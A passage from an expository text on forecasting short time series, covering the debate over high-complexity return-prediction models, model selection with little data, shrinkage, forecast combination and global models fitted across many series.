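Kelly and colleagues judged the forecasts mainly by the investor's Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by its standard deviation. The variance of the strategy's returns rose sharply when the number of features was close to 12 and fell again beyond that, as double descent predicts. The average return kept rising as they added features. Kelly gives a Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 a year for the most complex models. Their alpha, the return that exposure to the market does not explain,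 had a t-statistic of 2.9. He advises using "the largest P you can compute," where P is the number of features. In *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere* (2022), the same three economists had reported gains in every asset class they studied, even with fewer than 20 observations.

A high Sharpe ratio does not require accurate forecasts. Multiplying every forecast by ten leaves the ratio unchanged but can greatly increase the squared error. Kaniel pointed out in a *Discussion* (2022) of the work that the Sharpe ratio was positive everywhere, even where the out-of-sample R² was massively negative. A forecaster who needs the size of next month's value, such as a shop deciding how much inventory to order, could not use such forecasts.

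### The objections

*Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (Brown, 2025) reports that at least six papers had challenged the findings by August 2025. *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) summarises several of them and adds the most damaging challenge.

Two of the objections are about averaging. The features are random, so Kelly and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of them, calculated a Sharpe ratio for each and averaged the ratios. Berk objected that an investor could not achieve this average. Buncic averaged the forecasts across the draws before measuring their performance, and found that it no longer improved with the number of features. Kelly and Malamud answered that an average of many small models is itself a complex model. That seems fair, but it also means the result does not favour one huge model over an average of small ones.

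Cartea, Jin and Shi showed that measurement errors in the predictors can limit the benefit of using a more complex model. Fallahgoul derived bounds implying that models cannot learn a complex relationship from training samples this small.

Nagel asks what the forecasts consist of. Let $Z$ hold the features for the 12 training months, $z_t$ the current features and $r$ the 12 returns. The ridgeless forecast is

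$$\hat r_{t+1} = z_t'Z'(ZZ')^{-1}r$$

which is a weighted sum of the 12 returns. The weights depend on how similar the current features are to those of each training month. With thousands of random Fourier features, the similarity between months $t$ and $t-k$ is approximately

$$\exp\left(-2\,\lVert x_t - x_{t-k}\rVert^2\right)$$

where $x$ stands for the 15 original predictors. (Kelly and colleagues also rescaled the features within each window, which changes the formula slightly.) The thousands of features are thus a roundabout way of comparing 15 numbers.

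Every least-squares forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes, with weights that come from the inputs. The problem with this method is its 12-month window. With a century of data, it would average the returns that followed months with conditions like today's, much as a nearest-neighbour rule does. Within a single year, slow-moving predictors such as the dividend-price ratio are nearly always closest to their current values in the latest month. The forecast therefore becomes an average of recent returns that gives the latest ones the most weight, which investors call a momentum strategy. When the predictors are volatile, all the past months are less similar to the current one, so the weights shrink and the strategy takes smaller positions.

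Nagel replaced the 12,000 features with a rule simple enough to calculate by hand. It weights the last 12 returns by 12/78, 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, and divides the result by the average variance of the predictors. He first reproduced the original ridgeless result exactly, with a t-statistic of 2.81 for alpha. He then removed a step that divides returns by their recent volatility, because it creates a little false predictability, and the t-statistic fell to 2.42. The simple rule had a t-statistic of 3.68. After he controlled for this rule, the complex model's alpha fell by about two-thirds and had a t-statistic of 0.94.

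Nagel tested whether this similarity arose because the model had learned momentum from the data. He added artificial noise to the returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. A model that learns from returns should then have stopped buying after rises, but this model kept giving recent returns positive weights, and its alpha became negative, with a t-statistic of −1.84.

He also scrambled the predictors by randomly flipping the signs of their monthly surprises. This destroyed much of the information they could contain about future returns, but preserved their persistence and changing volatility. The strategy's information ratio, which measures alpha relative to its risk, fell only from 0.255 to 0.228.

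His last argument is about how much an investor could learn in principle from 12 observations. He considered a setting like the numerical examples in the original paper, in which the inputs explain a sixth of the variation in returns. An investor who knew the true coefficients would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.3, while one who had to estimate 12,000 coefficients from 12 months of data would have a ratio of about 0.02. Even if returns contained no noise, the second investor's ratio would be only about 0.1, compared with roughly 0.3 in the actual data for models of this size.

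This calculation assumes independent inputs of equal importance, which is the least favourable case for a smallest-norm solution. Real features are closely related and vary mostly in a few directions, so the ceiling could be higher. But Nagel argues that persistence makes learning harder, because it is difficult to estimate the effects of predictors that hardly move within a year. The tests with altered data do not depend on the ceiling, and they are better evidence that the model did not learn its strategy from the 12 returns.

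### The defence

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the challenges have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They distinguish nominal complexity (the number of parameters) from effective complexity, and discuss how the smallest-norm solution constrains a model without an explicit penalty.

One dispute is over the original models' lack of an intercept. Buncic found that simple models did better once he included one and changed the averaging. *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), a set of university slides on the debate, gives Kelly and Malamud's answer that leaving out the intercept was meant to stop the model from simply learning momentum. If Nagel is right, the model still produced a momentum strategy.

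Kelly and Malamud also ran a placebo test with artificial predictors that were as persistent as the real ones, and these did not reproduce the strategy's success. Nagel responds that the artificial predictors had constant volatility, which removes the part of the mechanism that shrinks positions in turbulent times. His sign-flipped predictors preserved that part, and the strategy kept most of its performance.

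A later defence accepts that the models forecast poorly and argues that returns are predictable anyway. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, calculate how much a linear method's fitted noise must add to its squared error. Call this amount $L$, as a fraction of σ². It depends only on the inputs, so the analyst can compute it without knowing the true rule. If $R^2_{\text{out}}$ is the model's out-of-sample R², the share of variation that the true rule explains satisfies, in large samples,

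$$R^2_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{R^2_{\text{out}} + L}{1 + L}$$

Suppose $L$ is 0.3. If there were nothing to predict, the model's R² would be about −0.3. An R² of −0.04 is better than that, and the formula implies that the true rule explains at least 20% of the variation. For actual market returns, Chen and colleagues also obtain a lower bound of at least 20%, although their forecasts had a negative R².

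That figure is remarkable for monthly returns, since forecasts rarely achieve an R² above 5%. The bound assumes that the noise has constant variance and is independent of the inputs, but stock market volatility changes a great deal over time. Even if the figure is right, it describes how well someone who already knew the rule could predict returns. Chen and colleagues say actual forecasts fall short of this because "in high-dimensional settings, regression overfits noise," which is the usual explanation for why flexible models fail on short samples.

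### What kept the variance down

Later work suggests that shrinkage kept these models from failing badly. In *Is Complexity Virtuous?*, Elmore and Strauss (2025) found that forecasts from a 12-month window with a large penalty had a 97.5% correlation with the average return over the past 12 months.

In 2026, Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with an intercept that the penalty does not shrink. They found double descent in the return data with windows of 12, 60 and 120 months. The error peaked when the number of features equaled the number of observations and then fell, but it stayed above the error from forecasting the window's average return. With a 12-month window and 12,000 features, the ridgeless model's squared error over 1931 to 2020 was about 1% higher than that of the average-return forecast.

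They also prove that if none of the features predicts returns, the best ridge penalty is infinite, which reduces the forecast to the average return. In practice, they chose the penalty each month by testing candidates on the latest observation in the window, and in 48% of months they selected the largest candidate. At the median penalty, the model had 12,000 features but only about 2.5 effective degrees of freedom, including one for the intercept. That is fewer than a linear autoregression with two lags and an intercept has.

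Guo and colleagues then replaced the features with blocks taken from randomly chosen other periods, to remove any information about the returns. In 100 such trials, about two-thirds of the scrambled versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the real one. This gives no sign that the model had found a signal in the predictors, although a weak one could be lost in so short a window.

Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, is more favourable to random features, provided that the penalty is large enough. He derives a minimum penalty below which they cannot beat a forecast of zero, however strong the signal. Above that minimum, they can beat it if the true pattern is suitably aligned with the features. A weaker signal requires a larger penalty, and the signal must be stronger if the relationship between predictors and returns changes after training. Portfolios that used his estimated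 minimum penalty did better than a simple strategy of betting on reversals.

These models were therefore still subject to variance, but shrinking their coefficients kept it under control. Some used an explicit penalty to do this, and the rest used the smallest-norm solution. Choosing that solution assumes something about the true rule, and an analyst could make a different assumption. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compares two such choices in models that price many stocks from 180 months of data. One minimises the sum of squared coefficients, and the other minimises the sum of their absolute values, which sets most of them to zero. The first had the higher Sharpe ratio with 1,000 parameters per observation, but the second overtook it with still more parameters.

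The 12-month models assumed that months with similar predictors have similar returns, which in such a short window means that next month will resemble the last few. This assumption fit the market from 1931 to 1974. Guo and colleagues find that a strategy based only on the 12-month average had a Sharpe ratio of 0.52 over that period, compared with 0.46 for holding the index. From 1975 to 2020, both this strategy and the model with 12,000 features had lower Sharpe ratios than the index.

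## Choosing a model when there is little data to choose with

The right amount of flexibility depends on how noisy a series is and how complicated the process that generates it is. The analyst knows neither, and has to use the same short series to fit the model and to choose settings such as the number of lags, the size of a penalty or the number of neighbours. The chosen settings vary from sample to sample, just as the fitted coefficients do. A method that would forecast well with the right setting can therefore forecast badly because the series is too short for the analyst to find that setting.

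### Penalising extra parameters

An information criterion adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of in-sample error, and the analyst picks the model with the lowest total. With Gaussian noise, the three most common criteria are, apart from a constant,

$$\text{AIC} = n\log\hat\sigma^2 + 2k$$

$$\text{AICc} = \text{AIC} + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

$$\text{BIC} = n\log\hat\sigma^2 + k\log n$$

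Here $\hat\sigma^2$ is the mean squared residual and $k$ is the number of estimated parameters, including the noise variance. AIC is Akaike's information criterion, which ranks models almost exactly as final prediction error does when $n$ is large. AICc is AIC with a correction for small samples. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, is designed to find the model most likely to have produced the data, which may not be the one that forecasts best.

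With 20 observations, the AICc correction adds 0.7 (12/17) to the penalty on a model with two parameters and 13.1 (144/11) to the penalty on a model with eight. This has little effect on the smaller model but nearly doubles the larger one's penalty.

Suppose the true rule has a single coefficient, so that $k = 2$, and the analyst compares it with a model that has six useless coefficients as well. On average, the useless coefficients lower the in-sample error by 32%. The larger model wins if they happen to lower it by much more. The chances in the last column treat the inputs as fixed:

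| Criterion | Penalty, $k = 2$ | Penalty, $k = 8$ | Fall in in-sample error needed | Chance of choosing the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 4.0 | 16.0 | 45% | 18% |
| BIC | 6.0 | 24.0 | 59% | 4% |
| AICc | 4.7 | 29.1 | 70% | 0.6% |

A strict penalty also rejects coefficients that would help. With 20 observations, an extra coefficient that explains 10% of the remaining variance would improve the forecasts on average, but AICc would include it in only about 45% of samples.

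AICc can still choose models that are too complicated. Montero-Manso and Scharth used it to choose between exponential smoothing models on simulated series, and it picked a model with a trend for about 23% of the series that had none. A neural network trained on simulations made this mistake for about 2% of those trendless series.

Hyndsight recommends AIC for series with fewer than 20 observations because they have no observations to spare for testing. In Hyndman's exercise on such series, AIC mostly chose models with at most one parameter. However, Hewamalage and colleagues point out that AIC values are not comparable between exponential smoothing and ARIMA, or between models with and without differencing. AIC's penalty also depends on the number of parameters, which is a poor guide to the flexibility of a random forest or a neural network.

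### Testing on later observations

Analysts can test each model on observations not used to fit it. A holdout test does this once, on the last part of the series. Rolling-origin evaluation, also called time series cross-validation, repeats the test from several forecast origins. For example, the analyst fits a model to 36 months and forecasts the 37th, then fits it to 37 months and forecasts the 38th. Each forecast uses only earlier values, as it would in practice.

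Holding out rows for testing leaves fewer for fitting, which hurts large models most. By the exact Gaussian formula, a linear model with ten coefficients has an expected squared error of 1.20σ² when fitted to 60 rows and 1.27σ² when fitted to 48. For a model with two coefficients, the increase is only about 0.01σ². An analyst who tests on 12 rows and then refits the winner to all 60 will therefore choose the smaller model slightly too often.

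### Cross-validation on shuffled rows

Ordinary K-fold cross-validation randomly divides the rows of the table of lags into K groups. The analyst fits the model K times, each time leaving out a different group and testing the model on it. Every row is used for both fitting and testing, which is useful when rows are scarce. But most of the fits use values that come later than the ones they predict, which is why many forecasters avoid the method.

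*A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) shows that K-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. If the model has enough lags, each row contains all the relevant past values, and the remaining errors are uncorrelated. If it has too few, neighbouring rows share part of their error, so the training rows contain information about the test rows that a real forecast would lack, and the estimated error is too low. A model with too many lags still has uncorrelated errors, so K-fold cross-validation can detect overfitting. In the paper's experiments, it compared favourably with testing on the end of the series.

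Hewamalage and colleagues recommend K-fold cross-validation for short series if the analyst checks the errors for autocorrelation. This check is weak on a short series, because with 50 observations a true autocorrelation of 0.2 will usually produce a sample value inside the 95% band for pure noise. K-fold cross-validation also requires a stationary series, and it does not work for exponential smoothing, which has to run through the series without gaps.

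Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that cross-validation can be biased even when the errors are uncorrelated. The noise in a test row becomes part of the lags in later rows, and the analyst uses those rows to estimate the coefficients, so the prediction for the test row is related to noise it should be independent of. The resulting bias can differ between models and change their ranking. It disappears as the series grows, but Lusompa does not estimate its size on short series, so it is unclear how much it matters in practice. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes a possible remedy, which is to leave a gap on both sides of each test observation. A gap of five rows on each side removes up to ten more rows from each fit, which is a large loss for a short series.

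In *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021) compared ten ways of testing models on 3,111 series, with 50 candidate models for each. The tests picked the best candidate only 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. The chosen model's error was typically 0.28% to 0.58% above that of the best candidate, but on series with fewer than 1,000 observations the gap was 1.19% to 2.25%. A single holdout did worst in both cases, and K-fold cross-validation was among the best methods on the shorter series. More than half of these shorter series had at least 500 observations, so the gap on a series of 50 could be considerably larger.

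Hassanat and Altarawneh (2026), in *EASYRESEARCH*, tested 15 real series and found a less favourable result for shuffling. On average, shuffled cross-validation predicted an error for its chosen model that was 19% lower than the model's later error. Scores from a final period, kept in time order, were right on average but just as variable, typically off by a factor of 1.46. The difference in bias between the two methods was not statistically significant.

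They also report that shuffled cross-validation chose a machine learning model for each of the five random walks they simulated, and that all five models forecast worse than the naive forecast, which repeats the last value. But they used shuffling only to compare machine learning models, so it could not have chosen the naive forecast. Random walks are also not stationary, so the result of Bergmeir and colleagues does not apply to them.

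### A dozen held-out points

Suppose one model's expected squared error is 10% lower than another's, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9 because the same unpredictable shocks affect both. On 12 held-out points, the worse model will have the lower average squared error about a third of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 185 held-out points, or more than 15 years of monthly data.

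Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, calculated how many times larger one model's squared error must be than the other's for the difference to be significant at the 5% level:

| Held-out points | Unrelated errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.18 | 1.69 |
| 20 | 2.16 | 1.41 |
| 40 | 1.70 | 1.27 |
| 80 | 1.45 | 1.18 |
| 160 | 1.29 | 1.12 |

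These figures assume Gaussian errors that are uncorrelated over time. Errors from forecasts several steps ahead are usually correlated, which raises the thresholds further. Ashley concludes that detecting a 20% reduction in squared error typically takes more than 100 held-out points.

Strong dependence within the series makes it harder to choose a model. Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, found that when they scored each held-out point separately, cross-validation chose the worse model more often if dependence was strong. Scoring the joint probability of a whole block of points was more reliable.

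Lei (2017) argues in *Cross-Validation with Confidence* that ordinary cross-validation tends to choose overfitted models because it ignores the uncertainty in the test sample. Lei instead proposes keeping a set of models that contains the best one with a chosen probability. On a short series, this set may include most of the candidates because there is too little data to rule them out.

### The best of many models

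Comparing more models makes the problem worse, because the best score then depends more on luck. Suppose ten candidates are exactly as accurate as a benchmark, and each one's errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the benchmark's but are otherwise unrelated to those of the other candidates. On 12 held-out points, the best candidate's squared error will on average appear about a third lower than the benchmark's, but this advantage will vanish in later forecasts.

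Choosing inputs before cross-validation has a similar effect. Hassanat and Altarawneh generated 100 rows of random data with 500 predictors unrelated to the outcome, then kept the ten most correlated with it. Cross-validating a linear model on those ten gave an R² of 0.27, but the model's R² on new data was −0.44. When they repeated the selection within each fold, using only the training rows, cross-validation gave −0.33. Any other step that uses the outcomes also has to be repeated within each fold.

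White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, calls this reuse of data practically unavoidable in time series analysis, because there is usually only one history to study. White's reality check tests whether the best candidate beats a benchmark by more than luck would explain, given all the candidates tried. It works as follows:

1. For each candidate, average the benchmark's loss minus the candidate's loss over the held-out periods, and record the largest average.
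2. Build an artificial history by drawing blocks of held-out periods at random. Use the same blocks for every candidate.
3. Recalculate the averages, subtract each candidate's original average so that none has a real advantage, and record the largest result.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories whose largest result exceeds the real one.

Using the same blocks preserves the correlations between the candidates' errors. A hundred very different models therefore raise the threshold much more than a hundred nearly identical ones, which raise it little more than a single model would. In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1998) used the method to judge the best share-trading rule against the full set it came from.

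The correction works only if the analyst includes every model tried, even those discarded early. Even then, blocks drawn from a dozen points are a poor guide to how the errors could have varied, and few real improvements would pass the test.

### Shrinking towards a simple forecast

When there is too little data to identify the best model, the analyst can avoid relying on a single one. One way is to move a flexible model's forecast part of the way towards a simple model's. Ridge regression does this by shrinking the coefficients, but the analyst can also take a weighted average of the two forecasts.

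Take a series with a known mean and one useful lag, observed 40 times. Averaging an autoregression's forecast with the mean has the same effect as halving the estimated coefficient. In units of σ², the expected squared error above the noise is approximately:

| True coefficient | Forecast the mean | Full autoregression | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
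| 0.8 | 1.778 | 0.025 | 0.451 |

Averaging the mean forecast equally with the autoregression's forecast beats both when the true coefficient is small, and the analyst doesn't need to know which is better. But the mean is a very poor forecast when the coefficient is 0.8, and averaging then multiplies the autoregression's excess error by 18.

The Yule–Walker method, a standard way of fitting autoregressions, has the same drawback. It estimates the coefficients from sample autocorrelations, which pulls them strongly towards zero when the series is short. Montero-Manso and Scharth compared it with other methods on simulated series of 12 to 64 values with five lags. It was the most accurate method for the fourth coefficient when the true value was near zero. But averaged over all true values, its mean squared error for that coefficient was 0.54, most of it from bias, compared with 0.12 for maximum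 likelihood.

### Prior knowledge about a seasonal pattern

An analyst may know that a series is seasonal even when the record is too short to estimate the pattern well. De Alba and Mendoza, in *Bayesian Forecasting Methods for Short Time Series*, forecast a year's total by assuming that each part of the year has a stable share of it. In 1989 and 1990, 8.1% of Mexico's foreign tourists arrived in January. Dividing the January 1991 count by that share gave a forecast of 6.17 million for the year, about 3% below the actual total. An analyst can update the forecast each month using the cumulative share so far.

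They then compared the method with ARIMA on household electricity use in Iowa City. They forecast the total for 1978 twelve times, once after each month of that year:

| Earlier data used | Bayesian method, average error | ARIMA, average error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.03% | 7.98% |
| 7 years | 1.16% | 0.53% |

With two years of data, ARIMA had to estimate the seasonal pattern and everything else from 24 observations. The Bayesian method had to estimate only the shares, and two years were enough for that. Five more years of data greatly improved ARIMA but not the Bayesian method, which was too simple to use the other patterns in the longer record.

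The table covers one series and one test year, and the December forecasts are exact for both methods because the whole year is known by then. De Alba and Mendoza report similar results on other series. Their method is Bayesian, but its prior distributions add almost no information about the parameters, and the useful prior knowledge is the assumption that the shares are stable.

If monthly shares of the annual total change from year to year, a forecast that assumes they are constant will be wrong. For example, if January's share rises from 8% to 9%, perhaps because a holiday has moved, a forecast of the annual total based on January alone will be 12.5% too high. The analyst can check whether the shares were similar in earlier years, but two years of data provide only two sets of shares to compare.

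### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Averaging the forecasts of several models also avoids choosing one. In principle, better models should have more weight. If two unbiased forecasts have error variances $v_1$ and $v_2$ and a covariance $c$ between their errors, the best weight on the first is

$$w = \frac{v_2 - c}{v_1 + v_2 - 2c}$$

A simple average of forecasts often beats a weighted average whose weights are estimated from past errors. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is that errors in estimating the weights reduce accuracy more than the best weights would improve it.

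Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best weights are 62% and 38%, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.939. Equal weights give 0.945, so knowing the best weights exactly would reduce the error variance by only 0.6%. Estimating the weight from $T$ past forecasts adds about $0.939/T$ to the expected squared error. With 12 past forecasts, the total is about 1.02, which is worse than using the better forecast alone. Estimated weights need about 160 past forecasts to do as well as equal weights. This is the same calculation as the break-even sample size, with the weight as the extra coefficient.

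Montero-Manso and Scharth trained a neural network on simulations to combine ARIMA and exponential smoothing, to avoid the usual problem of estimating weights from each model's past errors. The method still had little advantage over an equal-weight average, beating it on between 48% and 59% of the series across six collections of yearly and quarterly data.

Equal weights work well when the forecasts are about equally good, but poorly when one is much worse than the other. If the error variances are 1 and 4 and the correlation is 0.5, the best weight on the worse forecast is zero. The equal-weight average has an error variance of 1.75, while weights estimated from 12 past forecasts give about 1.08. A difference in accuracy that large is often visible even in a short record, so an analyst can drop a clearly bad method before averaging the rest. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the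 forecasts share, such as missing the same sudden fall in sales.

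## Learning one model from many series

A short series contains too little information to estimate a flexible model, and often too little to choose one. But an analyst rarely has only one series; a retailer forecasting one product's sales usually has sales records for hundreds of others. A local model is fitted to one series, and a global model is fitted to many series together. To fit a global autoregression, the analyst builds a table of lags for each series, stacks the tables and fits one model to all the rows.

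Suppose the retailer has 60 months of sales for each of 500 products. With 12 lags, each product gives 48 rows. If the mean of every series is known to be zero, estimating 12 coefficients from 48 rows adds about 0.34σ² to the expected squared error, by the exact formula for independent Gaussian inputs. The stacked table has 24,000 rows, so estimating the 12 coefficients once for all products adds only 0.0005σ². A rule with 1,200 coefficients would add about 0.05σ². These figures assume that the noise in one product's sales is unrelated to the noise in another's. If a recession lowers sales of every product at once, the 24,000 rows contain less information than they would if the noise were independent across products.

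Pooling introduces bias if the series follow different rules. If each series has one useful lag, and the coefficients average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 between series, a global model that uses 0.5 for all of them has an average squared bias of about 0.013σ². A local model avoids this bias, but estimating its coefficient from n observations adds σ²/n to its expected squared error. The global model forecasts better until each series has about 75 observations. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it loses this advantage before each series has 20 observations.

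### What a single rule can reproduce

The global model in this example has bias because a single lag doesn't reveal how persistent a series is. In *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021) prove that a global model with enough lags can produce any set of forecasts that local models can, however different the series are.

For any local method and any collection of series, some global model gives the same forecasts. We can prove this by pairing each series' full history with the local method's forecast for it. Series with identical histories get the same forecast, because the local method is a fixed procedure applied to the same data. The pairs therefore define a single function from histories to forecasts, and a global model that uses this function reproduces the local method's forecasts.

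This argument fails for regression in general. Montero-Manso and Hyndman give the example of predicting both ice cream and umbrella sales from the temperature. The two predictions differ at the same temperature, so no single function of temperature can produce both.

It can also fail for forecasting if the rule uses only recent values. Two series might match over the last 12 months but differ before that. Local models fitted to the full histories could give them different forecasts, but a global model with 12 lags would give them the same one. A global model may therefore need more lags than the local models it replaces.

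The proof shows only that a suitable function exists. That function could be a lookup table with one entry per series, which would be useless for new data, and the proof does not show that any fitting procedure would find a better one. In practice, a nonlinear function of many lags can be more useful, because the lags show how persistent or seasonal the series has been and the function can adjust its forecast accordingly.

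### Two bounds on the error

Montero-Manso and Hyndman then compare how much local and global models can overfit. They assume that errors are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, that the $K$ series are independent, that each has an effective sample size of $N$, and that the analyst chooses from a finite number of rules.

For a single rule fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average in-sample error is misleading. The chance that it falls short of the expected out-of-sample error by $t$ or more is at most $2e^{-2NKt^2}$. If the analyst picks the best of several rules after seeing the data, this limit has to be multiplied by the number of rules. A global method picks one rule from a set $\mathcal{J}$. A local method picks one rule from a set $\mathcal{H}_i$ for each series, so the number of possible combinations is the product of the sizes of all these sets. Setting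 the limit equal to δ and solving for $t$ gives two bounds, each of which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$E_{\text{out}}^{\text{local}} < E_{\text{in}}^{\text{local}} + \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log|\mathcal{H}_i| + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

$$E_{\text{out}}^{\text{global}} < E_{\text{in}}^{\text{global}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{J}| + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

Here $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ are the in-sample and expected out-of-sample errors, averaged over all the series. The square root is the margin for overfitting. As series are added, the numerator grows in the local bound, because each one adds a term to the sum, but stays the same in the global bound.

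Suppose there are 100 series with an effective sample size of 50 each, and δ is 0.05:

| Method | Rules to choose from | Margin for overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 1,000 for each series | 0.264 |
| Global | 1,000 | 0.033 |
| Global | $10^{12}$ | 0.056 |
| Global | $10^{300}$ | 0.264 |

A global method would have to choose from $10^{300}$ rules for its margin to be as wide as that of a local method with 1,000 rules per series. With $10^{12}$ rules, its bound is still lower than the local method's if its in-sample error is no more than about 0.21 higher. Doubling the number of series narrows the margin of a global method with 1,000 rules from 0.033 to 0.023 but barely changes the local method's margin.

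In real models, coefficients can take any value, so the number of rules would be infinite. Montero-Manso and Hyndman make it finite by noting that a computer stores each coefficient as one of about $2^{64}$ numbers. If every lag has one coefficient, a global autoregression has the same margin as a set of local ones when it has as many lags as all of them together. For 100 local models with three lags each, that means 300 lags. A series of 60 values is too short for 300 lags, so on short series the practical way to add flexibility is to use curved terms or a neural network.

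A method with a lower bound may still forecast worse, because both bounds describe the worst case and the true errors may be far below them. With 64-bit coefficients and three lags per series, the local margin in the example would be 1.15, which is more than the largest possible error. Montero-Manso and Hyndman call preferring the method with the better bound a heuristic. The bounds also describe an average over the collection. For any one series, a local method choosing from the same rules has the better bound, because it can pick the rule that fits that series best. A product with unusual sales could therefore get worse forecasts from a global model even if the average improves.

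### Global models on real collections

Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested deliberately simple global models against automatic ARIMA, exponential smoothing and other local methods. On the 617 monthly series from the first M-competition, a global linear autoregression with 25 lags forecast better than all the local methods. It used the same 25 coefficients for every series, while automatic ARIMA needed about 1,600 parameters in total.

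The error dropped by almost 30% when the number of lags increased from 12 to 13. With 13 lags, a linear rule can take the latest value and add the change that occurred at the same point a year earlier, which is impossible with 12. A single short series has too few observations to estimate a rule like this well.

They also compared in-sample and one-step out-of-sample errors on the M1, M3, M4 and tourism collections. The local methods tended to have lower in-sample errors, but the gap between their in-sample and out-of-sample errors was larger. The global linear model had the smallest gap, and even a global neural network with thousands of parameters had a smaller gap than the local methods. This is direct evidence that the simple local models overfit, because much of their close fit to the series did not carry over to new observations.

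Linear global models were sometimes too rigid. On the 1,428 monthly series from M3, the shortest series limited the number of lags, and the linear model was much less accurate than the local methods. Adding squares and cubes of the lags helped, and a neural network with five layers nearly matched the local methods. Regression trees did worse than the linear model. The linear model beat the local methods on M3 only when the shorter series were dropped to allow more lags, so that result is of little use to an analyst whose series are short.

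On the 23,000 yearly series from M4, a single model with 24 coefficients, for 12 lags and their squares, achieved a MASE of 3.01, which would have ranked second in the competition by that measure. However, these experiments tried every possible number of lags, and an analyst would have to choose one without seeing the test errors.

The collections do not have to be uniform. As a hard case, Montero-Manso and Hyndman pooled all 100,000 M4 series, from hourly to yearly, and used only 12 lags:

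| Method | One-step MASE |
|---|---|
| Local ARIMA | 0.762 |
| Local exponential smoothing | 0.764 |
| Local Theta | 0.775 |
| One linear model | 0.928 |
| One linear model per frequency | 0.856 |
| One neural network | 0.815 |
| One neural network per frequency | 0.763 |
| One neural network with extra features | 0.760 |

The extra features describe each series, including its frequency, such as monthly or yearly. With these features, the network was about as accurate as the best local method. Twelve lags alone had not been enough for it to tell such different series apart.

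Another experiment split the 48,000 monthly M4 series at random into ten groups and fitted a linear model to each group. The ten models forecast better than both a single model for all the series and the local methods. Because the groups were random, the series within them were no more alike than in the full set, so similarity cannot explain the gain. With so many rows of data, estimation error was negligible and extra flexibility did almost no harm.

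Global models can still overfit. On a collection of 767 monthly hospital series, the error fell as lags were added, levelled off and then rose steeply.

### The M4 and M5 competitions

The most accurate methods in M4 learned from many series but also used local models. Montero-Manso and Scharth describe the winning method as using exponential smoothing for each series and a recurrent neural network for the part of the signal that smoothing could not capture. Combinations of standard statistical models were nearly as accurate. One of these, FFORMA, set the weights with a model trained across series, so it also used information that no single series contained. Purely global methods achieved good results soon after the competition.

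Machine learning won more clearly in M5, where the series were retail sales. Montero-Manso and Hyndman note that gradient-boosted trees did very well there, particularly when they also used external information. XGBoost and LightGBM, which had trouble with single short series, are methods of this kind. In M5 the trees learned from many related series at once, so their success is no evidence that they would suit a single short series. It is also unclear how much they gained from pooling and how much from the external information.

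### Learning which ARIMA model to use

An analyst can also share less than a whole forecasting rule between series. In *MetaARIMA*, Cerqueira, Inácio and Soares (2026) transfer only the choice of ARIMA model. For monthly and quarterly data, they consider 400 versions, which vary in the number of lags, past errors and differences.

The method first fits every version to the M4 series and records which ones forecast each series best. It then trains a model to predict, from 42 summary features such as the strength of the seasonal pattern, which versions will be in the top quarter. For a new series, it shortlists 25 promising versions that are not too similar. It compares them by AICc on the most recent observations, drops the worst half, doubles the number of observations and repeats until one version is left. It estimates that version's coefficients from the new series alone.

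This method had a lower MASE than automatic ARIMA on seven of nine other collections of monthly, quarterly and yearly series. On the three monthly collections, it was the most accurate of the classical methods tested. The Theta method did better on the yearly collections, whose series average only 25 to 28 observations. Sharing the choice of model does not reduce the error in the model's coefficients, and that error matters most when the series is very short. The summary features are also hard to measure from 25 observations.

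### Training on simulated series

The extra series can be simulated. Montero-Manso and Scharth trained neural networks entirely on simulated series. In one experiment, they generated a very large number of series, each with up to 64 values, from an exponential smoothing model with random smoothing parameters and starting values. They trained a network to predict what came next in each series. The trained network forecasts a new series in a single step, without further fitting.

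The network has far more weights than a short series has observations, but those weights are fixed before the network is applied to the series. Estimating them adds no variance from that series. The forecast still responds to noise because the observed values are the network's input. How strongly it responds depends on what worked well on average in the simulations.

A network trained on many simulated series can learn to estimate the parameters of a simple model from little data. For exponential smoothing with a trend and seasonality, one such network had a mean squared error of 0.020 for the parameter that controls how quickly the level updates, compared with 0.060 for maximum likelihood. Part of this gain comes from shrinkage. In a simpler version with one parameter, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the network's estimates were pulled towards 0.5. This reduces the average error over the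 simulated series, but maximum likelihood was more accurate for some true values. If real series had parameters unlike those in the simulations, shrinkage could make the estimates worse.

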